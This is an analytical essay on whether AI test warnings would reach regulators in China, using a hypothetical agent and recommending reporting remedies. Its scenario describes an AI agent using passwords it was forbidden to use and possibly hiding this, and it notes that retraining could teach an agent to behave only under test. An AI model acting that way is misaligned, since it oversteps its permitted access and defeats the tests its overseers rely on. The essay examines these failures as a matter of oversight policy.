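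The manager will want to run the test again, which is good practice but can mislead. If the agent misbehaves in 1.5 per cent of tasks, the chance that it behaves perfectly in a rerun of 100 tasks is

0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

With three reruns, the chance that at least one comes out clean is 1 − 0.78³, or about 53 per cent. A manager who reports only the cleanest rerun can then truthfully tell the company's leaders that the agent passed, although the agent has not changed. Chinese cities could similarly improve their air pollution figures by discarding the worst hourly readings.

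The team might also retrain the agent on the tasks it failed. That could fix the problem or teach the agent to behave only when a task looks like a test.

### The launch decision

The warning is most likely to stop with the company's leaders. A delay would disappoint investors and help rivals, and a report to the regulator could turn a delay of days into one of months. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical American company in a similar position. Its tests show dangerous capabilities, and it is unsure of its safeguards, but it uses the model internally because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. The scenario is not evidence, but Yu Xuewei reasoned similarly when he excused Ruihai's unlicensed work by pointing out that many other companies did the same.

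The leaders would probably act on the result. They might remove the agent's access to passwords or postpone the launch by a few days, and then feel that they had dealt with the matter. Their silence would not strictly be concealment.

An outside evaluator hired by the company sees only what the company shows it and hopes for another contract. Ruihai's assessors recorded 19 faults and declared all of them solved. An AI evaluator could likewise declare a problem solved after one clean rerun. An evaluator who refused might be replaced, just as Yu found a second assessor when the first turned him down.

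The city government is outside the CAC's reporting chain but may hear of the trouble before any regulator does. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that the Chinese state typically holds minority stakes in private AI companies. It influences their strategy through board seats and preferred shares but leaves daily operations to private managers. Local governments rely more on financial incentives and selective oversight than on strict enforcement.

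A board member from a city investment fund might therefore learn why the launch is late, and would have a financial reason to want it back on schedule. In Tianjin, Yu had to bribe port officials for similar goodwill. But a minority shareholder cannot order managers to hide a test result, so the city is more likely to discourage a report than to block one. Cheng and Lim did not study safety reporting, however.

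### Regulators and national leaders

A provincial regulator that did receive a report would have less to fear than Wuhan's health officials had, because the blame would fall mainly on the company. Passing the report on would also protect the regulator if something went wrong later. But its officials answer to provincial leaders who may be proud of the company, and the regulator may already have approved one of the company's models. Wei and Heim (2025) warn in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could damage their reputations.

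The CAC in Beijing would have to decide whether six failures in 400 matter, but its experience is mostly with other risks. According to Zhang and colleagues, a national standard for generative AI services lists 31 kinds of risk concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. An agent could do well on all of them and still use a forbidden password. The first national experts in Wuhan had a similar difficulty when they looked mainly for patients linked to the market.

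If national leaders took the warning seriously, they would probably act fast and say nothing in public, as they did after the teleconference of 14 January 2020. A recent case suggests they might be more open. In early 2026, Chinese technology companies and local governments quickly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team publicly warned that the agent might delete emails and important data if it misunderstood its user.

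Beijing can therefore warn people about a misbehaving agent. But OpenClaw was already widely used, so a private order could not have reached everyone who had installed it. If a model is unreleased, officials can deal with the danger by phoning one company.

### Predictions for companies and officials

About three in four predictions made with 75 per cent confidence should come true. One contrary case would therefore not refute any of them. The last column describes a pattern that would refute them.

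| What a company knows | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous signal, such as six failures in 400 tasks | It does not tell a regulator before launch | 90% | Records show that developers routinely report such signals |
| A clear, repeatable test result without victims | It fixes or delays the model, but does not tell a regulator before launch | 75% | In at least half of known cases, the company reported before launch |
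| Harm that is already public | It meets the legal deadline for reporting, but its first public statement leaves out what its own tests had shown | 65% | Several companies publish their earlier test results within a week of the harm |

Companies will probably be more honest about public harm than about what they knew beforehand. Once customers have lost data, the authorities will hear about it anyway, and a late report only adds a penalty. But outsiders may not suspect that an earlier test result exists, and that result could show that an apparent accident was negligence.

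| What officials know | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous signal that a company has reported | The province tells Beijing, and the launch goes ahead | 60% | Provinces often sit on such reports, or Beijing often stops launches because of them |
| A clear test result without victims | Beijing restricts the model privately and does not name it in public for at least a month | 80% | The CAC repeatedly names Chinese models and describes the danger before release |
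| Serious harm that is already public | The official investigation blames the company and perhaps local officials, but nobody at the CAC's headquarters | 80% | Published investigations hold national AI regulators responsible |
| A danger that could spread abroad | Beijing does not warn Washington until there is evidence outside China | 80% | American officials confirm several warnings that arrived before any such evidence |

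The prediction about blame is based on Tianjin, Wuhan and Zhengzhou, where those punished were mostly companies and local officials. It is not quite certain, because the Tianjin investigators also recommended penalties for six people in central ministries.

Predictions that companies will stay silent are hard to check because outsiders cannot count the warnings that companies withhold. The known cases will mostly be ones where something later went wrong or an employee talked. The CAC could make the predictions much easier to test by publishing how many warnings companies send it each year about models they have not yet released.

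The predictions about companies depend little on China. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about a real break-in, so an American company might well not disclose six laboratory failures. The predictions about officials depend much more on Chinese politics, especially the lack of any outside body that can investigate national leaders.

### How far the analogy holds

In some ways, AI warning signs are easier to suppress than the bad news in the three disasters. Relatives of the people who died in Zhengzhou kept asking questions, but a worrying test result has no victims whose relatives would ask about it. Even if the AI agent that was tested later causes damage, investigators may struggle to connect the damage with a test from months before.

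Fewer people could raise the alarm, too. Thousands of doctors in Wuhan could read a lung scan, but perhaps a dozen people in the company would understand the second log, and managers can quite easily pressure a group that small. The company is also racing competitors to release a product, which the hospitals in Wuhan were not.

Other differences should make reporting better. China has tens of thousands of hospitals and many chemical warehouses, but few developers of advanced AI. A survey by Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, covered only 13, few enough for the CAC to call in a morning. AI also has the attention of national leaders, who before an accident rarely take an interest in a warehouse.

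Computers also record a great deal without anyone deciding to report it. Such records helped investigators in Tianjin and Tianshui, and investigators could similarly use an AI company's logs to learn what it knew. But these records mostly help after a disaster, and only if someone with authority demands them before they disappear.

Outside testing has a similar limit. A company that lets anyone download its model should expect researchers to discover bad behaviour within weeks, which gives the company a reason to look for it first. But researchers may not have the same tools and permissions as the company's own agent. If the company offers the model only through its website, it can also see who is testing the model and withdraw their access.

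Warnings from abroad may be the most underrated advantage. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from researchers at Anthropic drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. Chinese officials can take a foreign warning seriously without accusing anyone in China of failure. Such a warning also gives engineers a name for what they see, which Wuhan's doctors lacked in December 2019. But a company could misuse the warning by arguing that its agent is no worse than everyone else's.

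Of these advantages, only the small number of developers and the foreign warnings are likely to help much in the week before a launch. The logs and outside tests make later exposure more likely, but a manager focused on the next few days may not give that risk much weight.

### Drexel and Kelley's argument

The best-known case for drawing on China's disasters to predict its behaviour with AI comes from Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an article in Foreign Affairs. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". They give several reasons:

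- Censorship produces "disaster amnesia". The public does not learn enough about accidents to demand change, so businesses stay careless.
- As a result, people in China are unusually optimistic about technology. Nearly four in five said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.
- China wants to overtake the United States, and a challenger usually accepts more risk than the leader.
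- Once something goes wrong, officials hide the early signs to protect their careers, and a small accident becomes a large one.

For the last point, they cite the famine of 1959 to 1961, the spread of HIV through contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS and COVID-19. In the HIV case, local officials suppressed evidence for years, and many were promoted even after the suppression became known.

Drexel and Kelley anticipate the objections that China regulates AI more than other countries and that its models are less advanced. They reply to the first that many of the rules exist to keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatens the regime, and to the second that engineers can copy an advanced foreign model and remove its safety features. The first reply is still reasonable, but weaker than it was in 2023, because TC260's 2026 framework also covers dangers that have little to do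 with censorship.

A more serious objection is that Drexel and Kelley's evidence is mostly about how China responds to disasters, while their conclusion is about how likely a disaster is. The expected number of catastrophes depends on how many risky systems a country builds, how often one goes wrong, and how often the response fails to contain it. If country A builds three times as many advanced systems as country B, accidents are equally common per system, and A's response fails half as often, A can still expect 1.5 times as many catastrophes. Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing AI, but they do not weigh that risk against China's.

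Drexel and Kelley also chose disasters that fit their argument. They leave out H7N9 bird flu and undercounts in democracies, such as the one in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. They also leave out Tianjin and Zhengzhou, where the central government published long accounts of what local officials had done wrong. Those investigations spared the top of government, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that China simply forgets its accidents. China also built a new reporting system after SARS and rewrote its health laws after COVID-19, although the system failed in Wuhan, as Drexel and Kelley point out, and the new laws came after their article.

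The survey is the weakest part of the argument. Public optimism does not prove that engineers are careless, and Kelley conceded in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that optimism alone does not necessarily make a country more dangerous. She was more worried about the causes of that optimism, including a loose safety culture.

The claim about China's responses holds up fairly well against these objections. Officials in Wuhan and Zhengzhou withheld bad news from the people who needed it, and their reasons for doing so would still apply to AI. The claim that an AI accident is more likely to begin in China than in America is unproven, and the best-documented incidents so far involve American companies.

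### Matching remedies to failures

The scenario's estimates suggest that a remedy would do most good by getting companies to report more. At present the result has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching the CAC in Beijing. That would rise to only 9 per cent if every provincial regulator passed on every report, but to 25 per cent if companies reported 60 per cent of such results instead of 15. Wuhan badly needed channels that bypass local government, but in this scenario companies never report most warnings to anyone outside.

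**Reporting without blame** reduces what a company or engineer loses by speaking up. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names before passing the reports to the aviation regulator, which, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975.

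A similar scheme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. Developers compete fiercely and guard their technical secrets, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the other aviation schemes. China would also have the problem of finding a recipient that companies trusted not to pass names to the CAC, and employers could still punish engineers who were immune from fines.

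**Near-miss reports** would cover warning signs that have no victims, because a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, so a system that recorded only serious injuries would miss most of the useful incidents. Even a near-miss rule might not cover the six failures, because Wei and Heim distinguish incidents from "issues", which are flaws not yet exposed to the outside world. The rule would have to include test results explicitly.

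An AI reporting rule would also need exact wording. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. A workable version for AI might cover any test in which a model used access it had been told not to use, or hid what it had done. That would catch all six failures without asking a manager to judge whether they were serious. But if the rule produced thousands of trivial reports, regulators could be as overwhelmed as China's laboratories were during the H7N9 outbreak.

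Zhang and colleagues propose that China require developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which state in advance what a company will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. This deals well with ambiguous signals, because the company has to choose its threshold before it knows which launch it will affect. Voluntary promises have a poor record. Only three of the 13 developers in Concordia AI's survey had published results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. None has done so, though five of the other 17 signatories haven't either.

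**Independent testing** does not rely on the company's willingness to report. Suppose an inspector with full access has an even chance of finding the password problem and reports straight to Beijing. The chance that the CAC hears of it would rise from 6 to about 53 per cent, a far larger increase than any other change considered here would produce. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing resident inspectors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power stations. The experiment with auditors in Gujarat suggests that the companies should neither choose nor pay these inspectors. China would first have to train enough inspectors who can read an agent's logs.

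**Protected whistleblowers** matter most when the company's leaders have decided to stay silent. Tip-offs exposed the hidden deaths in Tumxuk and Shenzhen, so they can work in China. But if only a dozen people had seen the second log, an anonymous tip about it would not stay anonymous for long. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with AI company employees, alongside a hotline staffed by experts. If officials interview everybody, no one draws attention by talking to them. Employees would also know whom to tell, unlike the worried staff in the American scenario.

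**Cross-border notice** addresses silence from top officials. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

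The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, raises the right questions: which events each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also argues that without reports nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks are changing. 玉渊谭天 belongs to China's state broadcaster, so some people in Beijing evidently want more than a hotline.

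*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, would have governments report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, which may be the most that two governments that distrust each other would accept. But the six failures meet none of these conditions.

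In a Caixin opinion article, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would address the problem more directly, since Beijing cannot warn Washington about a test result that a developer never sent it.
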